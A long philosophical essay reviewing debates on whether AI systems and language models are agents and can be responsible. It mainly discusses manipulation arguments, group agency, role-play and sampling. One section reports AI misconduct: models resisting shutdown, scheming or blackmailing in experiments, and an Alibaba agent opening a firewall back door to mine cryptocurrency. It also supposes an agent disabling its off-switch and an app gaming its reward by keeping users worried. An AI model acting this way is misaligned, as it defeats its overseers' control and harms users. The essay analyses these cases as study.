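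Popa grants AI systems minimal agency because she thinks they differ from simple tools. A hammer's shape makes its use obvious, whereas the causes of a learning system's behaviour form a long chain that nobody fully understands. She uses the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, who are much less willing to count machines as agents, and says that behaving as if it follows a goal may be enough for a system to qualify. She denies only that such systems are moral agents or bear responsibility. The claim that a language model does nothing at all because its goals are human goes further than hers.

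Popa's account is most useful when something goes wrong. Suppose that after many conversations the app classifies its user as feeling better and stops recommending help, and the user falls ill again. Engineers may be unable to say which calculation caused the mistake, but they know what the app was for and that it failed to do it. Popa would hold the designers and programmers responsible, and possibly the clinicians who thought the app suitable for that patient.

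### Design as manipulation

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also concludes that today's machines are not responsible for what they do, but for a different reason. He thinks responsibility requires control, intention and knowledge, and that machines don't meet the first of these conditions, while companies can meet all three. He doesn't require consciousness, since we blame companies that feel nothing. Machines appear at first to meet all three conditions too, because they can rank their options, store a description of the world and of their goal, and learn what counts as harm.

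He separates limits on what someone can do from influence on how they choose. Suppose X wants Z to suffer, and secretly stands ready to block anything Y might do to spare Z. Y, who hates Z anyway, spreads lies about Z. X never has to step in, and Y is responsible because Y did what Y wanted. Now suppose X instead tampers with Y's mind, so that Y can't conceive of doing anything except harming Z. Y may still choose between spreading lies and emptying Z's bank account, but is no longer responsible. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this kind of influence "covert nonconstraining control", in which the victims do what they want, but somebody else has arranged what they want.

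Courtenage argues that design does the same to a machine. Its designers have to fix the beliefs and desires from which it chooses, because otherwise they could not be sure it would achieve their goal. Making its choices partly random would not free it, since the designers also decided that it should follow the random result. Nor would letting it rewrite its own code, because it would judge each change by standards from the original design. He still describes machines as intentional agents that choose what to do, so his argument, like Popa's, is about responsibility, not whether they act.

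Courtenage allows one possible exception, a robot whose only instructions are to make people happy by being happy itself and to learn how from people who seem happy. Its design might be so general that the designers' influence falls below some threshold, as a teacher's influence on a pupil usually does. He doesn't say where the threshold lies.

A general-purpose language model is closer to this robot than to Courtenage's typical machine, a program that examines faces to find candidates for promotion. Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5 to be helpful, but nobody designed it to make travel maps or games about raccoons. Its makers also lack the assurance that Courtenage thinks every design must provide, which is one reason they test models for unwanted behaviour after training. But post-training shapes a model's manner and values more thoroughly than any teacher could shape a pupil's, so it is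 unclear which side of the threshold a language model falls on. Courtenage's claim that a designed desire undermines control doesn't depend on what machines can do, but his claim that designs bind machines tightly to specific goals described the machines he had in mind in 2023.

Hakli and Mäkelä had already defended a version of that second claim in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). They noticed that critics usually name some capacity that robots lack, and engineers then promise it in the next model. So they assumed that robots had all such capacities, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values, and argued that how the robots acquired them would still count against the robots. They repeated the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

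They rely on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented, but has thought carefully about her life and cares about many things more than philosophy. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, when she reflects on her new life, approves of it just as Ann approves of hers. Mele says that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not.

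Mele's account also covers agents that, like a robot, had no earlier values for anyone to replace. If an agent comes into existence with desires that it is powerless to get rid of, he counts them as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a learning robot must have at least one such desire, because without something like a reward function to maximise, it would have no motive to do anything, including learn.

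This describes language models badly. The training algorithm needs the reward, but the finished model runs without it. If the model wants anything, what it wants need not be the reward. Hakli and Mäkelä also say that the source of the compulsion need not be an agent. This is a problem for their argument because people would then have compelled desires too, since natural selection gave them a dislike of pain that hardly anyone can lose.

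Hakli and Mäkelä's best example is a harsh soldier who brings up his son to share his values. The son becomes a mercenary, but after some years of killing he grows uneasy, rethinks his aims and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could do this. If they are right, this is a serious difference between robots and people, but the difference is in whether an agent can give up the aims it started with, not in who supplied them.

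### Five ways of depending on people

People who say that an AI system "depends on humans" may mean any of five things. Other agents depend on people in the same ways.

| Dependence on others for | Child | Soldier | Employee | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of goals | Parents instil values | Commanders choose the mission | The employer sets the task | Founders write its purpose |
| Being started | Parents conceive the child | The army sends the order to move | A manager assigns the work | Founders register it |
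| Direction while running | Adults often step in | Officers give orders | Supervisors check progress | Members carry out everything it does |
| Upkeep | Parents provide food and shelter | The army provides supplies | Wages pay the rent | Staff, investors and customers keep it going |
| Meaning of outputs | Other speakers supply the words | Signals follow an army code | The law makes a signature binding | Courts and customers recognise its contracts |

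**Direction while running** can defeat agency altogether. Popa says that nobody would credit a robot with agency while it operates under remote control, even if it performs some sequences of movements by itself. Derk Pereboom's four-case argument shows where the limit lies, although he designed it for a different purpose. It is a manipulation argument, a type that, as De Marco and Cyr describe it, usually begins with somebody manipulating a person into an action, for instance by brain surgery. In all four of Pereboom's cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

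- Neuroscientists control Plum's brain from moment to moment.
- Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life, and have left him alone since.
- Plum's family and community trained him strictly to reason selfishly.
- Plum is an ordinary man in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine everything.

Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible while the neuroscientists control him, and that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make him responsible. He concludes that nobody would be responsible in a deterministic world. Some critics reply that some manipulated people are responsible and others are not, because only some meet a further condition. Pereboom calls this a soft-line reply in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*.

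In three of Pereboom's four cases, Plum kills White, whether or not he deserves the blame. The case in which neuroscientists constantly control him is different. Pereboom stipulates that Plum meets the usual background conditions for agency in every case, as Demetriou notes in *The Soft-line Solution*. This is hard to accept if somebody else decides each step of Plum's thinking, because the killing then looks like something the neuroscientists do with Plum's body.

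Taking orders is different from being under remote control. An officer who tells a soldier to capture a bridge leaves it to the soldier to work out how, and the soldier can refuse. A soldier who shoots a prisoner on a direct order still does the shooting, though the order may reduce the soldier's blame. An employee whose manager has to approve every payment still makes the payments. Likewise, a coding agent still acts when its user approves each command before it runs, because the user can stop the system but doesn't write the commands. If the user dictated every command and the model only typed it out, only the user would be acting.

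By this standard companies are the doubtful case, since a company can do nothing unless its members act. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who developed an influential theory of group agents, argue that a company can still hold views that its members don't. Suppose a ferry company has three directors and a rule that a ship sails only if the weather is safe, the crew is rested and the hull is sound. The board votes on each condition separately. One director votes no on the weather, another on the crew and the third on the hull, so each condition passes by two votes to one and the ship sails. Yet each director, deciding alone, would have kept it in port. The decision to sail is the company's, although only the directors did anything to produce it.

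*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) extends the theory to machines. For List, an intentional agent must have representations of how things are and how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both. He argues that an AI system above some threshold of autonomy is a new agent, distinct from its designers, owners and operators, however it came into existence. He excludes remotely piloted drones. He also argues that AI systems can become more autonomous than companies because, once running, they may need little or no human participation.

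Hakli and Mäkelä agree that robots can run without continuous human control, but they think that companies are not fit to be held responsible, because a company's members created it for their own purposes and control everything it does. Courtenage concludes the opposite about companies, arguing that a company shares in the freedom of the people who make it up and can revise its aims, while a machine contains no people and remains bound by its design. This argument is hard to reconcile with the view that dependence on people is the problem, because a company depends on people more completely than a machine does. For Courtenage, the problem is that a machine has no free will of its own and no human members to supply it.

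Popa puts most weight on an AI system's dependence on people for its goals, but this dependence at most limits responsibility. Beth got her new values from the brainwashers, but she is still the one who writes her papers. *Aborting the zygote argument* (Kearns 2011) discusses a more extreme case from Mele. A goddess assembles a fertilised egg in a deterministic world, knowing everything that the resulting man, Ernie, will ever do. Some philosophers conclude that Ernie isn't free, and that nobody in such a world would be. Kearns replies that the case is no threat to compatibilism. Both sides assume that Ernie acts, and disagree only about whether he acts freely.

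Ordinary cases support the same conclusion. List observes that parents help to make their children who they are, but can't normally be held responsible for what those children do as adults. A bookkeeper who doesn't care about selling shoes still does the shoe shop's accounts. But the bookkeeper took the job to pay the rent and can leave it for a better one, while a language model may have no aims behind the one it was given. That makes the model more like a soldier who has known only the army and wants only to carry out orders. We might pity such a soldier and blame the commanders more, but the soldier would still be the one fighting.

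A company can also retrain its model at any time, which parents can't do to an adult child. If other people could rewrite someone's values every night, that person would still act during the day, but it would be unfair to treat those actions as evidence of a settled character. This is a good reason to hold the people who rewrite the values largely responsible.

**Being started** matters much less. A language model does nothing until someone runs it, but a soldier may also stay in barracks until an order comes, and nobody starts their own life. How much the starter decides in advance is what counts. Two systems given Willison's prompt for the raccoon game made different games, so the prompt did not decide everything. A system that never begins anything unprompted lacks initiative, which is one reason to rank a chatbot below a coding agent that finds its own next task, but this doesn't rule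 out its acting once started.

**Upkeep** by other people would disqualify a language model only on the strictest accounts of minimal agency, which require an agent to keep itself in existence as a bacterium does. Popa deliberately sets self-maintenance aside. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and staff. A patient on a ventilator needs much the same but can still make a will, and a child who can't yet find food can still throw a cup. Depending on others for upkeep makes an agent vulnerable and gives whoever pays for it power over the agent, but it doesn't make the agent's actions theirs.

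**The meaning of outputs** is a harder question. Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, points out that AI systems learn from data that carry human meanings, intentions and purposes, mostly through language. Noller therefore treats AI as an extension of human agency rather than a separate agent. But people also get the meanings of their words from others. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell the difference. A company's contract likewise means nothing unless people recognise it.

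If Searle is right, a machine depends on people more deeply than Putnam did. Putnam relied on botanists for the meaning of one word, but he had thoughts of his own, whereas on Searle's view nothing in a computer is about anything except by our interpretation. Such a system would have no beliefs or desires, so on the standard theory this would rule out intentional agency as surely as remote control does. But the argument would then rest on Searle's claim about original intentionality, and the fact that people designed the machine and gave it its goals would add nothing to the argument.

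So a language model that works for hours after one short request may be acting, even though it needs people to train it, start it and keep it running. To be responsible, List argues, an agent must also be able to judge right and wrong and respond to those judgements, have the information it needs to do so, and control its choices. In 2021 he thought that existing systems were far from meeting these conditions, but he saw no reason in principle why a machine could not meet all three. He also warned against calling a machine responsible merely to avoid a responsibility gap, since nobody would call a hurricane responsible for that reason.

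### Goals that nobody wrote

Popa's claim that the goals AI systems set themselves are sub-goals fitted the systems of its day. She cites a 2019 review which found that most approaches to machine autonomy did not show systems identifying their own goals. Two publications from 2026 question whether the claim must hold for every AI system and whether it still holds for current ones.

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Chai and Railton point out that people mostly set AI systems' final goals for now, but that this is not part of what agency is. They list seven dimensions of agency: representing the world, having or acquiring goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. None of these requires goals to come from a particular source. Natural agents change their final goals as well as their plans, because an agent with fixed responses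 adapts poorly to new circumstances.

One of their examples of how much a system can do without reaching that point is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it improved as they removed human input, and it discovered strategies that no person had taught it. But it never questioned whether to try to win, so everything it discovered was a means to an end its developers had chosen, and Popa could accept this whole description.

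Chai and Railton's comparison with children is more of a challenge to Popa. They note that children in many cultures begin, at three or four, to resist adult requests that seem harmful or unfair. They think that AI agents will need some of the same independence to be safe, since a system that simply adopted its user's goals would also serve malicious users. If engineers managed to build a system with this independence, it would sometimes reject the goals people gave it. Popa could reply that the engineers wanted it to do this, so even its refusals served their goal of safety. But wanting their children to stand up to bullies doesn't make a child's refusal the parents' act.

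*Goals Without Authors* (2026), from LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safer designs for AI, argues that goals nobody chose are already appearing. The paper distinguishes explicit agency, which engineers add by running a model in a loop until it finishes a task, from "implicit agency", which is goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate writers who had goals, so it picks up patterns of pursuing goals, including bad ones. For example, people generally don't want to die, and models have sometimes resisted being shut down. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for pursuing goals consistently, which can strengthen tendencies that nobody intended.

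LawZero's most striking example comes from a December 2025 preprint by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba. They reported that one of their AI agents had connected to an outside address, in effect opening a back door in the company's firewall, and had used company processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's security department discovered the activity. LawZero also relies on experiments in which models schemed or resorted to blackmail, but concedes that these were partly contrived and that such studies have tended to show signs of implicit agency without establishing where it comes from. LawZero's account of how training produces such goals is therefore plausible but largely theoretical.

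Suppose the designers of Popa's mental-health app can't measure well-being directly, so they reward the app whenever a user comes back the next day. The app learns that worried users come back more often, and begins to keep its users worried. Nobody wrote that goal into the app. It isn't a sub-goal of improving mental health either, because a sub-goal is pursued for the sake of a higher goal and dropped when it stops helping, whereas the app would go on worrying people even though this made them worse. At most it serves the goal of getting users to return, which the designers never wanted for its own sake.

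One possible defense of Popa is that many apparently new goals are ordinary sub-goals. If someone tells a system to finish a task at all costs and it disables the program that could stop it, it is still pursuing the task it was given. This answer covers much of LawZero's evidence, and might even cover the Alibaba case if the agent was gathering money or computing power for its assigned work, but it doesn't cover the app that worries its users.

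Popa's discussion of two other machines suggests a second answer. An exploration rover on Mars teaches itself new ways to move and falls into a hole, and a toy robot learns to run around a flat and injures a child. Nobody planned either event, but Popa judges both by human standards. The rover failed to explore, and the toy broke the rule that entertainment must not endanger children. A defender could likewise treat the worrying app as a product that fails to do what people made it for.

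That is the right way to decide whether the app is defective and who should fix it, but it doesn't show whose goal the app was pursuing. A sheep that jumps a fence has failed by the farmer's standards, but it jumped to reach the grass on the other side. Popa's defender can add, as Johnson did about the self-learning worm, that the designers took a risk and should answer for the result, but that doesn't settle whose goal it was either.

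The best answer is that a goal no person wrote may still not belong to the machine. To be the system's own, a goal would have to be more than a by-product of training. It might have to matter to the system, or be one that the system would keep or give up on reflection, as the soldier's son gave up war. LawZero's account of the Alibaba agent doesn't show that mining mattered to the agent, or that the agent would have tried to mine again after the company stopped it.

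## Whether a chatbot that predicts text can act, 2022 to 2026

The Alibaba agent could start programs and open connections, but a chatbot in its plainest form only writes replies, one predicted token after another. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, philosophers disagreed about whether writing a reply counts as doing anything. Some described ChatGPT as an agent without intelligence, and others as having a kind of intelligence but no agency.

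### Agency without intelligence

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argued that people had separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. In his view, language models process the form of texts statistically, without thinking, reasoning or understanding, and often get the results that people get by grasping what the texts mean. He still counts them as agents, and contrasts them with a sea wave, which affects what it hits but can't learn to improve its effect, as ChatGPT did through reinforcement learning. Earlier cultures, Floridi writes, knew this kind of agency only in animals and in the spirits they believed in.

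Floridi's evidence that the models lacked intelligence included ChatGPT's failure, in January 2023, to name the only daughter of Laura's mother. That kind of evidence is now out of date. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, a 2026 paper on machine creativity, mentions that an OpenAI model has since disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Floridi's description no longer fits if intelligence means solving hard problems, but solving them doesn't refute him if it means understanding what one is doing, as Searle argued with the Chinese Room.

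Floridi's claim about agency has a different difficulty, which is that a model's weights change during training but stay fixed while it answers users. By then, the model has stopped learning in the sense that set it apart from the wave. Floridi could reply that an agent only needs to have learned, just as a pianist who can't learn new pieces can still play the old ones. But then Menace, the matchbox machine, would still be an agent after its operator stopped adjusting the beads. Floridi might accept that, but it shows that he uses "agent" in a weak sense.

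### What can be up to a chatbot

Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), disputes both parts of Floridi's phrase. She argues first that ChatGPT's writing involves intelligence, because ChatGPT doesn't produce meaningful texts alone. A user has to find the right prompt, check the result and correct it. Van Lier therefore credits the text to a "collaborative agent" made up of the user and the model, with the user in charge. She takes the idea from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who had applied it to automated cars and weapons.

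This fairly describes someone who drafts an essay with ChatGPT and then revises it, but not someone who asks for a letter of complaint and sends the first version unread. That user understood the request, but only the model could have understood the letter before it was sent.

Van Lier also objects that Floridi and Sanders's definition of an agent does not distinguish a person from an earthquake. This is a little unfair, since they went on to require that an agent be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Following the philosopher Helen Steward, van Lier proposes a more demanding definition, in which an agent is something that things can be "up to". An animal has to eat, but it settles when to eat, which way to go to the food and how fast to swallow it. What an animal can settle depends on its nature and surroundings, and van Lier adds its personal history. An agent therefore follows stable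 patterns that others can learn but can always depart from them, which van Lier describes with Edmund Husserl's phrase "indeterminate determinability".

Van Lier leaves open whether a language model qualifies. The model's probabilities give its output a pattern, and random sampling produces departures from that pattern. But she asks whether training on text amounts to a personal history, and whether the model is predictable or the people it imitates are.

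The phrase from Husserl isn't enough to decide the matter, because it also fits a loaded die, which has a stable pattern and sometimes departs from it but doesn't settle how it lands. A language model doesn't settle its answers through the random draw either. Engineers can switch the draw off by always taking the most probable token, and the model will still answer one question well and another badly. If the model settles anything, it must do so in how it arrives at its probabilities.

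In a later paper, *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and the physicist Gorka Muñoz-Gil concluded that language models were not yet agents. On their account, an agent develops new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open everything it finds. They argued that a chatbot stands in for a type of human behaviour and has no individual past to shape its later goals.

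In 2023, researchers used ChatGPT to run the inhabitants of a simulated village, who stored memories, made plans and acted on both. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought this experiment came close to producing agents, and say one can argue that the inhabitants were genuine agents inside the simulation, although the researchers who built it compared them to Disney characters. The inhabitants sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or embellished what they knew. These are engineering problems, so the verdict that language models were not yet agents applied to the systems of 2024 and could change.

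### A library that talks

In *Transforming Agency* (first posted in 2024, revised in March 2026), Barandiaran and Almendros concluded more firmly that language models are not agents. They tested the models against a strict reading of the three conditions for minimal agency that Barandiaran had helped formulate in 2009.

**Individuality** requires a system to produce or at least sustain itself, as a bacterium does by building the membrane that separates it from the water. A language model depends on people for its existence and upkeep. It is also hard to say what would have to sustain itself. It could be the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it is computing.

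The **normativity** condition requires a system to have standards of its own. A bacterium's standards come from its situation, since sugar sustains it and poison destroys it. A language model's standards come from engineers, who define the error that training reduces, and bad answers don't endanger the model. As evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros note that ChatGPT can often find its mistakes when someone asks it to look, but doesn't notice them otherwise. This is no longer true of all systems, because Willison's found by itself that its raccoon was invisible and fixed the fault. The underlying point still stands, because the invisible raccoon didn't threaten the system.

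Language models partly meet the third condition, **interactional asymmetry**, which requires an agent to be the source of what happens between it and its surroundings. A hospital patient benefits from a nurse's care but isn't the one acting. ChatGPT resembles the patient because a prompt starts it and it keeps no internal state from one step to the next. But each token it writes becomes part of what it reads next, so it partly steers itself. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs.

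That comparison supports the other side, because Leonard obviously acts. Like the model, he lacks memory, but he wants something and can fail to get it. This suggests that normativity is the most important of the three.

Barandiaran and Almendros allow that a person's habits, like a living cell, can form a self-sustaining system. Acting on a habit strengthens it, and the resulting identity supplies its own norms. Someone who regards herself as a philosopher, for example, struggles to get a sentence right partly because she holds herself to the norms of that identity. A chatbot's weights are fixed, so being patient with one user doesn't make it more patient with the next, even though its steady manner may look like such an identity.

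They also admit that their conclusion depends heavily on their starting point, a tradition that explains minds by the way living bodies cope with their surroundings. If having a mind instead consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world, they write, it is difficult to deny that systems like ChatGPT are agents.

They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". It is an automaton because it carries out long sequences of operations without help but can't set its own norms. It is an interlocutor because it converses and because it mediates between its users and the written knowledge in its training data. They think Floridi had it backwards, and that language models are better understood as collective intelligence without agency, where the intelligence is that of the people who wrote the texts. They worry that calling the machine the agent misplaces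 agency and responsibility that belong to people.

Barandiaran and Almendros's most original idea is "midtended" agency, which describes what happens to a user when a program completes sentences as they type. The program contributes text while the writer is still working out what to say. A notebook, by contrast, extends a person's memory without suggesting anything, and an assistant carries out a request that the person has already formed. They call this agency "midtended" because it falls between what a person intends internally and what a passive tool extends.

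Suppose you are writing a letter of condolence, and software that has read your old letters suggests a line about how the dead man used to sing in the car. You hadn't thought of that, but it is true, so you keep it. You write and send the letter, but the decision to mention the singing didn't begin with you, and you didn't supervise the software as van Lier's user does. Barandiaran and Almendros rely on descriptions of what such writing feels like, not on experiments, so it is unclear how often this happens. If they are right, a person's own action can depend on a machine for part of its intention, even if the machine isn't an agent.

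### The actor and the part

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested understanding a chatbot's conversation as role-play. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of why people see human traits in machines, explain that this idea is attractive because it lets us describe human-like talk without crediting the system with human properties it lacks. If a chatbot writes that it is sad, we can treat this as pretend play rather than the expression of an inner self.

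The comparison with theatre also suggests which things a chatbot might really do. An actor who says "I will" in a wedding scene doesn't get married, but an actor who drinks a glass of water on stage really drinks it. The role-play view therefore casts doubt on whether a chatbot really promises, confesses or holds opinions, but not on whether it really deletes a file when it does so in character. And since the actor drinks the water, not the character, the agent, if there is one, would be the running model or the system around it rather than the character called Claude or ChatGPT.

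The role-play view faces a difficulty because actors have minds of their own. An actor playing Macbeth knows that the dagger is rubber and hopes for good reviews. If a language model has no beliefs or aims apart from those of its parts, no one is playing the parts, and "role-play" is a metaphor for text that reads like a part. If it does have such beliefs or aims, it has the kind of inner life that the view was supposed to let us avoid assuming.

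Barandiaran and Almendros mention an experiment in which a user asks a chatbot to think of a number, keep it secret and do some sums with it. An actor could do this while playing any part. A chatbot that writes nothing down has nowhere to keep the number between steps, although a model that writes out hidden working before it replies could keep it there. So when a chatbot says it has a number in mind, there may be no number. This is a reason to distrust what the character a chatbot plays says about itself, but it doesn't show that the system does nothing.

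Post-training makes a language model much more likely to play one part than any other. The model becomes less like an actor as that part becomes harder to dislodge, since we wouldn't say that someone who had behaved the same way all their life, whoever they were with, was only playing a role. But Freire and colleagues report that language models can still answer moral questions from several incompatible points of view, which is more like an actor's range than a settled character.

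### Why sampling is not choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a June conference paper, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible. The argument runs:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is what free will amounts to, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
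4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and that capacity, and so lack free will in this sense.
5. Therefore language models are not morally responsible.

"Intrinsic" intentionality, a term Keshet takes from Searle, is another name for original intentionality.

To support the first premise, Keshet compares a liar with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The lie expresses a commitment, however bad, and we can ask the liar to answer for it, whereas the seizure expresses nothing. Negligence is a harder case, because we blame a babysitter who dozes off if the child is hurt, though dozing off expresses no commitment. Keshet could answer that the babysitter had committed herself to watching the child.

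Keshet illustrates the second premise with promises. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands what would count as keeping it, and can later admit to having broken it. Keshet argues that if a system's states are about promises only because people interpret them that way, its behaviour may look committed, but it has no standpoint from which to undertake anything.

The conclusion follows from the first two premises and the first half of the fourth, so the third isn't needed, though it explains the paper's title. A chatbot that has given one answer might have given another, and someone could take this for choice. Keshet defines free will as control and ownership of one's actions, and can therefore reply that a random draw makes an answer unpredictable without making anyone its author. This is correct, and for the same reason chance didn't help to explain John's freedom in Johnson's example.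 But Keshet still has to show that nothing like choosing is involved in setting the probabilities.

Keshet bases that largely on how the models learn. Keshet writes that a model in training predicts the next token of an existing text and always sees the true preceding tokens, not its own guesses. Engineers call this teacher forcing. The paper states that "sampling is not used during training" and that the model learns statistical regularities of language, not what is true.

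That is accurate for pre-training but not for reinforcement learning, which has been part of ChatGPT's training from the start. In that stage, the model learns from its own answers, as *Transforming Agency* also describes.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an equation and two are correct. If a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version of the method, the algorithm makes the tokens in each correct attempt more probable, with a weight of 0.75, and those in each wrong attempt less probable, with a weight of 0.25. Learning at this stage depends on sampling. If the model always took the most probable token, all eight attempts would be the same, each would score exactly the average, and the model would learn nothing.

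Part of Keshet's argument still holds after the correction. Drawing at random is not choosing, even when the learner improves by doing it. Menace also learned from moves that its operator drew blindly, and nobody thinks the matchboxes chose those moves.

The case against original intentionality is weaker, however. When a program checks the answers, training rewards the correct one even if another was more probable, so regularities of language are no longer all that shapes the model. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that if training preserves an internal state because it helped to produce factually accurate answers, the state has acquired the function of tracking the facts and can therefore be about the world. Dretske's theory also traces content to a history of learning. Searle would reject both views, so Keshet can keep the premise by siding with Searle, but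 then the details of training are irrelevant to the argument.

The correction does not affect the point about ownership. Keshet's example is a model that writes in one context that people ought to keep their promises and in another justifies breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding. If these are separate conversations, the model has no record of the first when it writes the second. Someone who pastes both into one conversation can get it to compare them and withdraw one. Keshet would say that the model has only written the words of a withdrawal. But the example is persuasive partly because the model lacks memory, which engineers can supply.

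Keshet also replies to compatibilists, who think that freedom requires only responding to reasons. Keshet argues that language models fail even that test because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. Barandiaran and Almendros agree that language models are not agents, but they warn against this kind of inference. A human brain can also be described as a collection of probabilistic processes, and they think that what matters is how the processes are organised. If they are right, finding out whether a model responds to reasons takes experiments like the one that Semler's account suggests, not just a description of the mechanism.

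### Beliefs and desires in a language model

Dennett used a chess program to illustrate what he called the intentional stance. The easiest way to predict its next move is to assume that it wants to protect its queen and believes that a bishop is under threat. We can predict much of what a chatbot will write in the same way, by assuming that it wants to help and believes that Paris is in France.

Keshet replies that treating a system as if it had beliefs doesn't show that it has any, and Freire and colleagues likewise call the stance a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature. But Dennett denies that there is any further fact about what a system really believes, so this reply only restates the disagreement. A better objection uses Dennett's own test of whether attributing beliefs to a system helps predict its behavior. Millière and Buckner note that a model's answers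 can change with the wording of the prompt. If a model affirms a claim under one wording and denies it under another, attributing the belief to it is a poor way to predict what it will write next. By Dennett's standard, a model may have stable beliefs about Paris but none about more obscure subjects.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), as summarised by Millière and Buckner, make a bolder case. They argue that we speak literally when we say chatbots answer questions, and that our ordinary practice of identifying such acts is reliable. In their view, answering makes sense as an act only if the answerer has beliefs and intentions, so we are justified in ascribing those to chatbots too. But somebody who doubts that a chatbot has intentions can reverse the inference and conclude that it doesn't literally answer, just as a cash machine doesn't literally refuse.

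On other theories, a belief is an internal state that plays a certain role, so researchers have to look inside the model for it. Millière and Buckner argue that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the model uses the information. For example, researchers can train a simple program to read from the model's internal activity whether the subject of "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is singular or plural. In experiments, erasing that information made the model worse at matching the verb to the subject.

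The same method offers a way to tell a mistake from a malfunction. Keshet says that a thermometer with a false reading is only malfunctioning, not mistaken. Suppose a model writes "are" after a singular subject, and researchers find that its internal state had marked the subject as plural. If correcting that state makes the model write "is", a false representation caused the error. The error then looks more like a mistake than a malfunction, at least if training gave the state the function of tracking grammatical number.

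Grammar concerns words, but a study of the board game Othello offers something closer to a representation of a situation. Researchers trained a model only on lists of moves and found a map of the board in its internal activity. When they changed the colour of one square in that map, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Later work suggested that the model relied on many local rules, some of them conflicting, rather than on one coherent picture of the game.

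The evidence for beliefs in full-sized language models is weaker. Herrmann and Levinstein count a state as belief-like only if it tracks the truth, is coherent, works the same way across subjects and guides what the model writes. They tested programs designed to detect whether a model represents a statement as true, and the programs did worse than chance on negated versions of the statements used to train them. That may mean the models have no such states, or only that these programs can't find them.

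It is harder to establish that chatbots have desires. Millière and Buckner report that, for Patrick Butlin, a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs for their value in reaching a goal over several steps. Models that engineers have trained on human preferences arguably qualify, especially with added memory. On this view, much of what could make a chatbot an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the stage that Keshet's account of training omits. But Butlin sets a higher standard for desires, which requires a system to use its goals in practical reasoning and to have learned a coherent set of them. In most current systems, designers specify the goals instead.

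In their 2026 review, Millière and Buckner conclude that such systems still have very limited agency and are closer to passive tools than to actors that start things themselves. On the functional theories, a chatbot may have something like beliefs and a thin kind of agency. The standard theory of action also requires something like a desire or an intention, and the case that a plain chatbot has either is weak.

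### Speaking only when prompted

A witness in court speaks only in answer to questions and still testifies, so the fact that a chatbot speaks only when prompted doesn't by itself show that it can't be an agent, as people often argue it does. The witness could refuse to answer, however, and van Lier asks whether a language model could choose not to respond. A model can't decline to run, but in a limited sense it could decline to respond, because one of the tokens it can produce marks the end of the reply, and nothing in principle prevents that token from coming first.

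The prompt also determines less than the objection suggests. If a user types 20 tokens and the model writes 980, by the end the model has written about 98 percent of the text it is processing.

*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* makes a much stronger version of the objection, drawing on Descartes and the linguist Noam Chomsky. It separates productivity, the ability to form endless new sentences, from creativity, the ability to use them freely. People's speech is creative in this sense because it suits the occasion, yet nothing identifiable in their surroundings determines what they say. Someone looking at a painting might remark on the frame or ask about lunch. A language model's output may be just as new and apt, but the paper argues that identifiable stimuli impel the model to produce it, while a person is only inclined to speak. The paper makes the same argument about agent systems.

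Chomsky had made a related point against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as a response to stimuli. When someone remarks on a painting, we can't say which feature of it was the stimulus until we hear the remark, so we can't use the explanation to predict what the person will say. But with a language model, we can list everything that went into the reply: the weights, the text and the random numbers.

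This is a real difference in what we know about machines and people, but it may not be a difference in how free they are. We have the list for the model because engineers built it and kept the records, while nobody has such a list for a person. The paper replies that we only assume human speech has sufficient causes too complicated to find. That is fair, but we would also be assuming something if we said there were none. Even with the list, we can't reliably predict from the prompt what the model will write, as the difference between Willison's two raccoon games shows.

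An engineer could set a timer to send a chatbot the word "continue" every minute, and it would never have to wait for a person again. Nobody would think the timer had turned the chatbot into an agent, so its need for a prompt can't be the only reason to doubt that it is one.

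## Agent systems that work alone for hours, 2023 to 2026

A timer only keeps a chatbot going, while an agent system can also respond to the results of its last action. In 2023 the best-known example was the simulated village. By late 2026, agent systems were finishing jobs that would take a skilled person days.

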